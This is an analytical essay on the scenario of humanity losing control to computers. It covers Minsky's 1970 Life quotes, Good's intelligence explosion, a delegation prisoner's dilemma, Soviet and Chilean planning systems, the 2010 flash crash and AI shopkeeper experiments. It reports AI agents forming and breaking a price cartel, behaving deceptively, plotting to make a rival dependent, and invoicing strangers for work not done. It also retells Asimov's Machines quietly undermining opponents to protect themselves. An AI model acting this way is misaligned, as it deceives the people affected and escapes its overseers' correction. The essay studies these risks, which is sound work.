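# Loss of human control over a machine-run society: the scenario in which humans survive only at the mercy of computers

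## The 1970 warning and the argument behind it

In the literature on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of human control over a machine-run society is a scenario in which people hand the management of their economy and defences to computers because computers do the work faster and more cheaply. Later the computers act against what people want, and by then people can neither correct them nor live without the services they run. Humanity may survive, but it can no longer change the arrangements it lives under.

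*Delegation* is giving a machine the authority to make a decision that people used to make. *Dependence* means that stopping a system would cut off things people need to live. Either can occur without the other. A town depends on its water pumps even though they make no decisions, and a chess club may delegate its pairings to a program that it could stop using tomorrow. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop the machines that make important decisions. To live at someone's *sufferance* is to live only because they choose not to prevent it, though they could.

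The best-known statement of the scenario appeared in the American magazine *Life* on 20 November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach reported on a robot in California and asked Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the founders of AI research, where such machines might lead. Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people "might never get it back". People would survive at the computers' "sufferance", and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky later disowned at least part of what Darrach printed.

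### What computers could do in 1970

The robot was Shakey, whose name Darrach misspelt throughout. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had proposed the project to a US Air Force research centre in December 1965 as a step towards machines that could do reconnaissance in hostile surroundings. By 1970 Shakey was a wheeled box with a television camera, an optical range finder and touch-sensitive antennae. Its computer stood in a separate room and held about 7 million bits, which is less than one megabyte.

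In Darrach's opening scene, a young scientist types an order to push a block off a platform. Shakey's wheels are too small to climb onto the platform, so the robot finds a ramp across the room, pushes it flush against the platform, rolls up and shoves the block off. SRI's robot did perform this task. *Shakey*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, reproduces photographs of it dated 7 October 1969. Shakey could also handle about 100 words of written English, which its program translated into a simple code and then into the formulas it computed with.

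Programs elsewhere did better in narrow fields. One played checkers so well that only a few of the world's best players could beat it. Another, by an MIT professor, used a banker's criteria to pick stocks for trust accounts and chose the same stock as the banker in 21 of 25 cases. Ordinary language was harder for programs to handle. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to make a machine recognize that "Mary had a little lamb" does not mean she ate it for lunch.

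The article's forecast is startling next to that page of instructions. Darrach quotes Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years", which meant between 1973 and 1978. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Then it would start to educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Darrach writes that he checked this with other people in the field, and that many thought the dates too optimistic and said it would take 15 years, but all agreed that the machine would come.

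### The argument, step by step

Darrach spreads the argument over several pages and several speakers, and he does not always make clear who is speaking. Put in order, with the speakers sorted out, it runs like this:

1. People delegate the big decisions. Darrach credits unnamed "Artificial Intelligence experts" with the belief that planners in industry and government, struggling with complexity, will gradually give computers nearly complete control of the economy. In his own voice he adds that the Department of Defense may have to do the same with strategy and tactics, for the sake of efficiency, cost and speed. "The scientists", also unnamed, expect diplomats to follow.
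2. Nothing guarantees that the machines will decide in people's interest. Darrach gives this point to Minsky in paraphrase. There is no guarantee unless people provide one, and providing one will be hard, since people have never managed to guarantee that their own decisions serve them well.
3. A machine may override its ethical instructions. Programmers could have it test every important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer that writes its own programs could "presumably" write one that cancelled the test. Darrach names nobody as the source of this step. He remarks that it requires no malice on the computer's part.
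4. The machine becomes too complex to monitor. "The men at Project MAC", the MIT laboratory where Minsky worked, reason that a computer able to program computers will soon lead to one able to design and build a far more intelligent computer, and so on indefinitely. Here Darrach quotes Minsky directly: "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." The remark that future computers may be too complex to keep track of is Darrach's own.
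5. People cannot switch it off. In a direct quotation, Minsky compares switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defence to cutting off its food supply.
6. People do not regain control. Darrach imagines a computer in charge of the economy or of nuclear defence that ranks its own efficiency above its ethical obligation, and Minsky, again in quotation marks, says people might never get control back.
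7. People live on at the machines' discretion. Both the sentence about sufferance and the one about pets stand in quotation marks as Minsky's.

The words Darrach attributes to Minsky cover the runaway spiral and the last three steps. The delegation step comes from Darrach and unnamed experts. Darrach, a journalist, assembled the steps into a chain, and he does not attribute the step where the machine turns from its instructions to anyone by name.

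That is a problem, because the later steps depend on it. If computers kept serving people faithfully, a society that could not switch them off would be vulnerable, much like one that cannot switch off its electricity, but nothing would be acting against it. Darrach supports the override step with a general claim that computers are becoming autonomous, and he cites two people for it. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum, at Stanford, had grown tired of reprogramming a computer for each new chemistry problem and had taught it rules for writing such programs itself. Lederberg was convinced that the method would extend to any field. Peter Ossorio, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, held that every system that does one thing after another has free will, because it always has more options than it can use and must choose among them.

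Neither witness gives Darrach's argument much support. A machine that picks among options by a fixed rule has not changed the rule. A program that writes chemistry programs cannot reach a separate set of ethical instructions unless somebody gives it access. Darrach mentions that many computer scientists, most of them hardware engineers by his account, dismissed talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". He treats them as too close to the hardware to see the larger question, but this does not answer their objection.

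The second step of the argument may be enough without the override, though, if a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still produce something its owners never wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already described that danger in 1960. This version of the argument does not require an explanation of how a computer would come to rewrite its own ethics.

A society can come to depend on even simpler machines. In 1970, Darrach thought dependence on computers was "by now irreversible." He claimed that disconnecting the computers used by the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail, food distribution and the large government bureaucracies would instantly disrupt them all and threaten complete breakdown. He may well have exaggerated, but those computers were ledgers and switching equipment, far simpler than anything Minsky was forecasting.

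The last step, however, from dependence on computers to survival at their sufferance, requires a far more capable machine. A computer that manages the grain trade badly can starve people without choosing anything. For people to live at its sufferance, it must be able to kill them or let them live, and something in it must determine which. Someone can therefore accept Darrach's picture of a helplessly computerised society without accepting Minsky's picture of its rulers.

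Darrach also reports that Minsky and Papert believed people would have to solve the problem of computer control before putting computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. The sentences about sufferance and pets come directly after this advice and read most naturally as describing what happens if nobody takes it. Minsky told Darrach that he had warned the Pentagon, which paid for most AI research, "again and again", and that the people there did not seem to understand.

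### A computer that designs a better computer

Irving John Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, had given the fullest account of the spiral in the fourth step five years earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

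Good made that last claim on the condition that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People often leave this condition out. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later wrote at length on whether such an explosion would happen, quotes the paragraph but stops just before the condition. A Gizmodo article on Good notes the same omission. It also quotes the paper's opening sentence, another that people tend to drop, in which Good recommends building the machine: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In an essay three years earlier, Good (1962) had pictured such machines, if "properly 'motivated'", making useful political and economic suggestions. That would make them advisers, without the authority that Darrach's experts expected them to receive.

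Good had seen the danger by 1959. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes him as saying that year that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good's explosion and Minsky's spiral are the same mechanism, and both men thought the outcome depended on whether people could control the machines' aims.

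Good's reasoning is valid as far as it goes, because a machine defined as better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. But this only shows that improvement would continue for at least one more round, not how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose each new machine gains half as much over its predecessor as that predecessor gained over the one before. Improvement never stops, yet the total gain never reaches twice the first one, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … stays below 2. If each gain is at least as large as the last, ability grows without limit. Even then, the growth might take months or centuries, depending on how long it takes to build and test each machine. Good passes over these uncertainties with the word "unquestionably", and Yudkowsky notes that many people have since disputed his claim.

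The version in Life has a further gap that Good's does not. Minsky's forecast begins with a machine of *average* human intelligence, and the average person cannot design a computer. Darrach therefore needs to explain how a machine that can grease a car and tell a joke comes to do research that only a few hundred people could do in 1970. He says only that it will educate itself "with fantastic speed". A machine might manage this by copying itself, working without sleep and reading everything, but Darrach does not make that argument.

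### Did Minsky say it?

People who appear in the article have disputed its accuracy, and Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected their complaints. Pamela McCorduck, in her history *Machines Who Think*, reports that AI researchers considered themselves the victims of "outright lies" and that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations that Darrach had attributed to him. Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told her that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach had never seen the robot run, because the team was switching computer systems the whole time he was there.

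Raphael's story fits the dates. According to his later history of the project, which *Shakey* excerpts, the team finished a first version late in 1969 and a second by the end of 1971, and between the two it replaced practically everything except the vehicle. The block-and-ramp task had been done and photographed a year before Life went to press, so Darrach could have written his eyewitness scene from pictures and conversation. He certainly got simpler things wrong, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He also writes that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, while Daniel Crevier, in a 1993 history of AI that Muehlhauser quotes, says that the robot could barely manage a straight corridor.

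Crevier writes that Minsky "vehemently denied" making the forecast and issued a letter objecting to the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that an intelligent system was between four and four hundred years away.

There is also some reason to doubt Minsky's memory. Muehlhauser found no source before 1981 in which Minsky endorsed the four-to-four-hundred-year estimate, and none before 1977 in which McCarthy said anything like it. In 1967, Minsky had written under his own name that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is much longer than three to eight years, which supports his denial, but it is also a much bolder prediction than four to four hundred years. In 1970, Minsky was probably more optimistic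 than he later remembered and less optimistic than Darrach made him seem.

In the accounts that Muehlhauser gathers, Minsky never specifically denies or acknowledges the lines about losing control to computers and surviving at their sufferance or as pets. Crevier and the 1997 interview deal with the forecast, and McCorduck mentions "quotations" without saying which. The rebuttal might settle whether Minsky said these lines, but Muehlhauser did not have a copy and ended his study by asking whether anyone still had one.

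American Heritage (2001) gives a second version of the joke, quoting Minsky as saying around 1967, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." This is bleaker than the version in Life, where being kept as pets is the lucky outcome, and it adds a time frame. The magazine gives no source. It also joins the beginning and end of Minsky's 1967 sentence about a generation without marking the clause it omits, which is a reason not to rely on its wording elsewhere. Minsky may have told the joke in more than one form, or somebody may have misremembered the version in Life.

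Minsky may also have made the remark without quite meaning it. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls preparing to interview him in 1993. A former associate of Minsky's pleaded with Horgan not to exploit his "penchant for outrageous utterances", and advised him to ask whether Minsky meant a remark and leave it out unless he repeated it three times. The advice concerned Minsky's talk in general, and came more than twenty years after the *Life* article. Still, Minsky told Horgan that human beings were "dressed up chimpanzees" who ought to devote themselves to creating something smarter, and it is easy to imagine him joking about pets to a reporter in 1970.

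An article Minsky signed is better evidence of what he thought. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage of it from the magazine's September 1966 issue. Minsky writes that to improve itself substantially, a program needs a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one. He sees no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. The programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but once people had built some with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he writes, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". After a cut in the reprint, he says that "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines ...", the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change human activities and aspirations.

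Minsky had already written in 1966 that machines might improve themselves rapidly and that people might not keep control of them. The passage doesn't mention handing over the economy or the nuclear arsenal, unplugging the machines, people being kept as pets, or when any of this might happen. The proviso is odd, but rather like him. It suggests he was not sure that keeping control was the right thing to want, whereas he comes across as worried in *Life*.

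The rest of the argument also predated Darrach's article. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines "to take control" at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a 1966 text by Cade that is even closer to Darrach's step about delegation. Cade argued that any nation that built a superhuman machine would want to use it for major policy decisions. If the nation restricted the information the machine received, the decisions would be worse, but if it did not, control of the nation would pass to the machine. Nations that held back would face domination by those that had gone ahead. So Darrach did not need to invent the argument, even if the quotations are unreliable. It is fairest to cite the famous lines as words that Life attributed to Minsky, and to judge the reasoning without relying on his authority.

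### What the failed forecast shows

No machine of average human intelligence appeared between 1973 and 1978. Good's predictions, which Muehlhauser lists, were also wrong. In 1959 Good guessed 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and in 1970 he predicted about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

The field as a whole was more cautious than readers of Life would have thought. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI research estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. These answers are hard to reconcile with Darrach's report that 15 years was a common estimate, unless he spoke mostly to enthusiasts. In 1963, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had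 considered whether machines would become smarter than people and take over. He thought that problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

The wrong date does not refute the argument, which concerns what would follow if people gave machines of a certain kind authority over things they could not live without, whenever such machines arrive. People can start delegating to machines and depending on them before then.

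But the failed forecast does weaken part of the argument. Darrach gives no separate evidence for the claim that the machine would go from average to genius in a few months, which came from the same quotation as the claim that it would arrive within eight years. Researchers who had misjudged how hard it was to reach ordinary intelligence were in no position to say how hard it would be to go further, and the same doubt applies to Good's "unquestionably". The failure also shows that a consensus of insiders is weak evidence when a reporter has picked the insiders. Someone in 1970 who accepted the reasoning and ignored the timetable would have been about right, and would have had decades to work on the control problem that Minsky and Papert wanted solved first.

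The warning matters more as its condition comes closer to being true, and by late 2026 the self-improvement step is no longer pure speculation. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, it had a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Anthropic said the same month that its Claude models, supervised by people, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

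## Handing economic decisions to computers

Darrach's unnamed experts expected planners to hand the economy to computers gradually. It would probably have to happen that way, because few electorates would vote for it outright. Thousands of managers and officials could each hand over some decisions for good local reasons, without anyone deciding to hand over the whole economy.

### From advice to authority

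A bank might buy a program to help with loans. At first the program recommends a decision and a loan officer makes it. She nearly always agrees with the program, so the bank asks her to review only the doubtful cases, and later only a sample. The program then in practice makes the decisions that are officially hers, though the bank never met to discuss whether it should.

Even a careful bank can end up here. Suppose the program gets 2 loans in 100 wrong, the officer working alone gets 5 in 100 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 7 loans in every 100, and the program will be right in almost three-quarters of those cases. If the officer overrules the program whenever they disagree, the bank gets her error rate instead of the program's and also pays her salary. She could recheck the loans they disagree on and catch some of the program's mistakes, but that takes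 time, and there are fewer mistakes to catch as the program improves.

This arithmetic holds only if the mistakes are unrelated and the future resembles the past. A program that misjudges one kind of borrower makes the same mistake with every borrower of that kind, and so do the copies at other banks. Its error rate also comes from ordinary years, so it doesn't show how the program will perform in a year when house prices halve. The officer who reads a sample once a week is also losing her skill. After some years the bank may be unable to lend without the program because it employs nobody who could take over if the program failed.

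A program doesn't have to be brilliant for firms to adopt it. According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 report on an AI shopkeeper, it only has to compete with human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

### When a rival delegates first

A cautious bank could keep its officers and accept the expense, but how long it can do so depends on its competitors. Suppose two firms each earn 6 while people make the decisions at both. A firm that delegates decisions to computers acts faster and takes 3 from a rival that doesn't. It also risks making mistakes that nobody catches and becoming unable to do without the system. Suppose it would pay 2 to remove those risks. If only one firm delegates, it gets 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 and its rival gets 6 − 3 = 3. If both delegate, neither is faster, so neither takes business from the other, but both still carry the risks and each gets 6 − 2 = 4.

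| Firm A's payoff, then firm B's | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A delegates** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B does not delegate, A gets 7 by delegating and 6 by not delegating. If B delegates, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. Whatever B does, A does better by delegating, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore delegate and get 4 each, although both would have preferred the 6 they had before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

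The result depends on the numbers, so it helps to see which ones produce it. Let *b* be the business that a delegating firm takes from a slower rival and *c* the cost of the risk. Let *g* be any gain in efficiency that a firm keeps even when its rival delegates as well (the table sets it at zero). Delegating pays for a single firm, whatever the other does, when *g* + *b* is greater than *c*. It pays for the two of them together only when *g* alone is greater than *c*. The trap therefore exists when

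*g* < *c* < *g* + *b*.

If *g* is greater than *c*, both firms are better off with the machines. Much past automation was probably like this, and few people want to bring back the operators who connected telephone calls by hand. If *c* is greater than *g* + *b*, neither firm delegates.

Much of the disagreement about this model is about *c*, which nobody knows because a firm cannot measure the risk of losing control before it happens. A firm that helps make a whole economy impossible to steer would also bear only a small part of the damage. Its own *c* is therefore smaller than society's, and firms will delegate in some cases where society as a whole loses by it. A firm that underestimates *c* badly enough will delegate even without competitors.

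Two firms can escape a prisoner's dilemma if they deal with each other for years, because each can punish the other for defecting. A government can also require both to have a human sign off on decisions, so that neither loses business by doing so. Escape is harder for countries because no government has authority over them, and the best-known early version of the argument is about countries.

### Mechanical ministers and Asimov's Machines

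Cade's dilemma of 1966 has the same structure, with nations in place of firms. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he calls the governing machines "mechanical ministers". He thought that any nation with such a machine at its head would quickly rise to world domination, and that this alone guaranteed somebody would build one, "if not in the Western world, then elsewhere". In the terms of the model, Cade makes *b* so large that no *c* could outweigh it. His point that a machine given restricted information decides badly also rules out the obvious compromise of delegating only a little.

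Cade gives no reason to think that a machine would govern so well. It might, but a government rarely gets to try a policy twice, and the results take years to appear, so even a very intelligent machine would have little to learn from. His conclusion, a single central authority over the whole Earth, does not follow from the dilemma either. If two equal nations both delegate, they remain equal. For one to rule the other, it would have to pull ahead and stay ahead, which would require something like Good's intelligence explosion.

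The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that machines merely as clever as people would have "enormous advantages in competitive situations", and that a culture that wanted to remain viable had very little choice about building them. He was thinking of asteroids and plagues as well as rival cultures. The pressure to build such machines is stronger between armed forces, where the slower side may lose a war.

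Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) reaches a similar end without any rivalry. In the 2050s four Machines, one for each of the world's Regions, work out what farms and factories should produce. Engineers developed them by having one computing brain help design a more complicated one, ten times over, and nobody can check the Machines' results any more. The Machines only answer questions, and people are free to ignore the answers.

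Then small things go wrong. A steel company produces more than it can sell, and a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the Machines why, and they reply only that the matter admits of no explanation. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying the advice. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin agrees, but thinks the Machines have allowed for this and are deliberately causing errors just large enough to make the society's members lose their influence. The Machines' first rule is to protect humanity, and Calvin reasons that they now count a threat to themselves as a threat to humanity.

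The story shows how an adviser could end up in control without ever getting the power to command, though it is not evidence that this will happen. The same people keep formal authority, but they follow the adviser's good advice, and the adviser corrects for those who don't.

Calvin is content with the arrangement. She tells Byerley that mankind never had a say in its own future, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it did not understand. This is partly true, since a wheat farmer in 1930 had almost no influence over the price of wheat. But a parliament in 1930 could repeal a tariff or close an exchange and see whether things improved. In Asimov's world, the Machines would have anticipated such a change and adjusted for it.

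### Two governments that tried

In the years around the *Life* article, two governments considered using computers to manage their national economies. One rejected most of its plan and the other built part of its plan, but neither put a computer in command of anything.

Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, started work in 1962 on the Soviet plan, known by its Russian initials, OGAS. He made his own version of the argument that checking takes too long, warning that the paperwork of central planning was growing so fast that by 1980 it would occupy almost the whole adult population. He proposed a network with one computing centre in Moscow, up to 200 in other large cities and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, through which planners would collect figures and calculate plans.

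In Benjamin Peters's history *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, took up the proposal on 1 October 1970, seven weeks before *Life* printed its warning. Its two most powerful members, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke against the network. He had seen a poultry farm near Minsk where computers switched on lights and music to make the hens lay, and he suggested that the country needed this sort of computing. The Politburo approved separate computer systems for factories and ministries and postponed the national network, which was never built.

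Peters attributes the refusal mainly to rivalry inside the state. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration each feared that the other would run the network. Factory managers and ministries were used to bargaining over figures that suited them, and accurate figures would have undermined this. The cost, which Glushkov estimated at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years, was another obstacle. Fear of a machine taking over the country seems to have played little part.

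This counts against Cade's expectation that if the West held back, the machine would come from a place where people were "more accustomed to iron dictatorships". The Soviet Union fitted that description and was competing fiercely with the United States, yet its officials blocked a far more modest system. But OGAS was a network of ordinary computers, so the advantage it offered over a rival was small and doubtful. The officials it threatened also had a say in the decision. The loan officer in the bank has no such say, so delegation that starts at the bottom of an organisation may meet much less resistance than a grand plan at the top.

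Chile got further with much less equipment. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development corporation, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run the firms that Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising. This became Project Cybersyn, of which Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is the fullest history. The team linked factories to a mainframe in Santiago by telex, a network of typewriters that sent text down a line. Factories reported figures such as output, stocks of raw materials and the number of workers absent. A statistical program compared the new figures with earlier ones and flagged changes that were unlikely to be due to chance. These warnings went first to the factory, and went to the next level up only if the managers there failed to fix the problem within an agreed time.

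The team also worked on a computer model of the whole economy and built a futuristic control room with seven swivel chairs. Most people remember Cybersyn for the chairs, but the room was a prototype and nobody ever ran the economy from it. Medina reports that by May 1973 the project had brought in about a quarter of the nationalised firms, some only partly.

Project Cybersyn's real test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring the government down, and shopkeepers and professional associations joined them. Flores and his colleagues turned the telex network into an emergency service. They received around 2,000 messages a day about which roads were open and where food, fuel and trucks were. Officials used this information to send their remaining trucks, by one account only about 200, to where they were most needed. People on the project believed this had kept the government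 going. But Allende also brought generals into his cabinet, and the strike ended soon after, so it is hard to tell how much difference the telexes made.

The mainframe hardly mattered in those weeks. Quick communication between people helped, and Flores and the ministers then decided what to do. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Cybersyn and OGAS both show that a government can want computers for the economy and still keep every decision for itself. No machine at the time could give a government advice reliably better than its own judgment, so neither project is evidence of what a government would do with one.

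### The market crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, people handed more decisions to computers, bit by bit. By 2010, computer programs were placing more than half the orders in American shares, by most estimates, and decided when to buy and sell without a person approving each trade.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs that afternoon's market plunge. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling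 program sold faster. It finished in about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

The futures price fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes from 2:41. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing contracts back and forth, with hardly anyone willing to keep them. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to climb.

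Individual shares took longer to recover, because many firms' programs had shut themselves off when prices moved too far. A few shares of large companies changed hands for a cent, and others for $100,000. By 3 p.m. most were back near their earlier prices. The Dow Jones index had been down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, and closed 3.2 per cent lower. Press estimates suggested that shares lost close to $1 trillion in value and regained most of it. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, some of them on that day, so human action also contributed to the fall.

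No person could have stepped in during those fourteen seconds. The pause was also automatic, but people had written the rule for it in advance, and it worked. So people can keep some control over a process too fast for them to follow if they foresee roughly how it will fail. It also mattered that stopping futures trading for five seconds does little harm, and that the exchanges could undo trades afterwards. Minsky's comparison with cutting off the food supply applies to systems that cannot be stopped without serious harm and whose actions cannot be undone.

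Each of the programs followed a narrow rule about its own trades, and the collapse resulted from how those rules interacted. No program was controlling the market, let alone the economy. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation of what happened in that half hour.

### AI agents in charge of a shop

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools such as email and a web browser so it can pursue a goal over many steps. Unlike the trading programs of 2010, which followed fixed rules, an agent can start from an instruction as loose as "make a profit" and work out what to sell.

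In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the office chat system. People from Andon Labs did the physical work, although Claudius once promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic reported that the shop had lost money after about a month. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells online for $15. It gave staff a 25 per cent discount although almost all its customers were staff, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

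Newer models and better tools helped a good deal. A second Anthropic report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Appointing a second agent as chief executive was much less useful. That agent granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing January's price for onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

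The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. This is a problem for any plan to replace human oversight with AI systems that check each other. In its first report, Anthropic had already worried that failures could spread through an economy in which many agents share a model and go wrong for the same reasons, somewhat as the trading programs did in 2010.

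Anthropic also kept control of the money, so Claudius had to go through a person before any purchase. The agents still needed people to help them with difficult customers, and hostile customers could do real damage. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts a trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, where the agent began with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

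Simulation allows fairer comparisons. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with suppliers who overcharge and deliveries that come late. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model from the start of the year, scored $8,018. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, as cited on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. The best model earns roughly a quarter of that. The top score has been rising by $822 a month. At that rate it would take almost five more years to reach the human estimate, though AI progress has seldom been linear for that long.

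In another version of the test, several agents compete, and the incentives in the payoff table appear in practice. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under false names. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take most of the customers. Shoppers gain when a price cartel collapses, but an agreement to keep people in charge could be broken in the same way if nobody enforced it.

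Competition may also decide which machines people delegate to. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company found none of the deceptive behaviour it had seen in earlier Claude models, and that Opus 4.8 also earned less. An owner who looked only at the balance would have gone back to an older model. Honesty may not have caused the lower earnings, since Opus 4.8 also did worse on a test that Andon Labs files under robotics. The deceptive behaviour returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes one run in which the model planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

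Agents have done much worse with real money and real customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models invent and run their own businesses. The fifteen businesses on its page made twelve sales in total, and all fifteen lost money, for a combined loss of $2,742. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven leading models $300, a computer and 72 hours each to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything. One invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done (the experimenters voided the invoices at once), and another was inactive for more than 40 hours straight.

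Andon Labs has gone furthest with a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a visitor from SFGate as saying the money was down to $60,000 by September. If the rent comes out of the same account, five months of it would explain $37,500 of the $40,000 drop.

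It is hard to say who runs that shop. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp the agent's decisions. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, and he sometimes ignores its instructions. Yet the agent has fired a worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone first had to remind it of the attendance policy, which it had written and then forgotten, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The people approving the agent's decisions are roughly where the loan officer was halfway through her story, though the bank's program was better at its job than this agent is.

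Running a small shop also involves little of what makes an economy hard to run. Researchers at Princeton came a little closer with CEO-Bench, in which an agent manages an imaginary software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The agent cannot see how satisfied customers are, and it may wait weeks to learn whether a decision worked. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went bankrupt and nearly all did worse than a simple set of rules that used no AI. A national economy has the same delays and hidden facts, but with millions of firms instead of one. It also has no single measure of success like a bank balance, because people disagree about who should get what.

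### What firms have handed over by late 2026

The number of firms that use agents and their profits are both poor guides to how much authority they have handed over. A company may have thousands of agents drafting letters for staff to approve and still have delegated no important decisions. In the payoff table, profits stay flat when all rivals delegate, because their advantages in speed cancel out. But profits would also stay flat if the agents weren't yet very good, or if firms hadn't worked out how to use them.

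Poor results have not deterred the people running the experiments, partly for competitive reasons. Andon Labs' founders, quoted in Observer, wrote that they opened their shop because "this future is coming regardless" and they would rather be first and watch closely. In September 2026 the company began offering its software to anyone who wants to hand a business to agents with access to email, phone and banking, though there is currently a waiting list. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of the company's staff without anyone approving individual deals, but the staff had agreed to take part and only office swaps were at stake.

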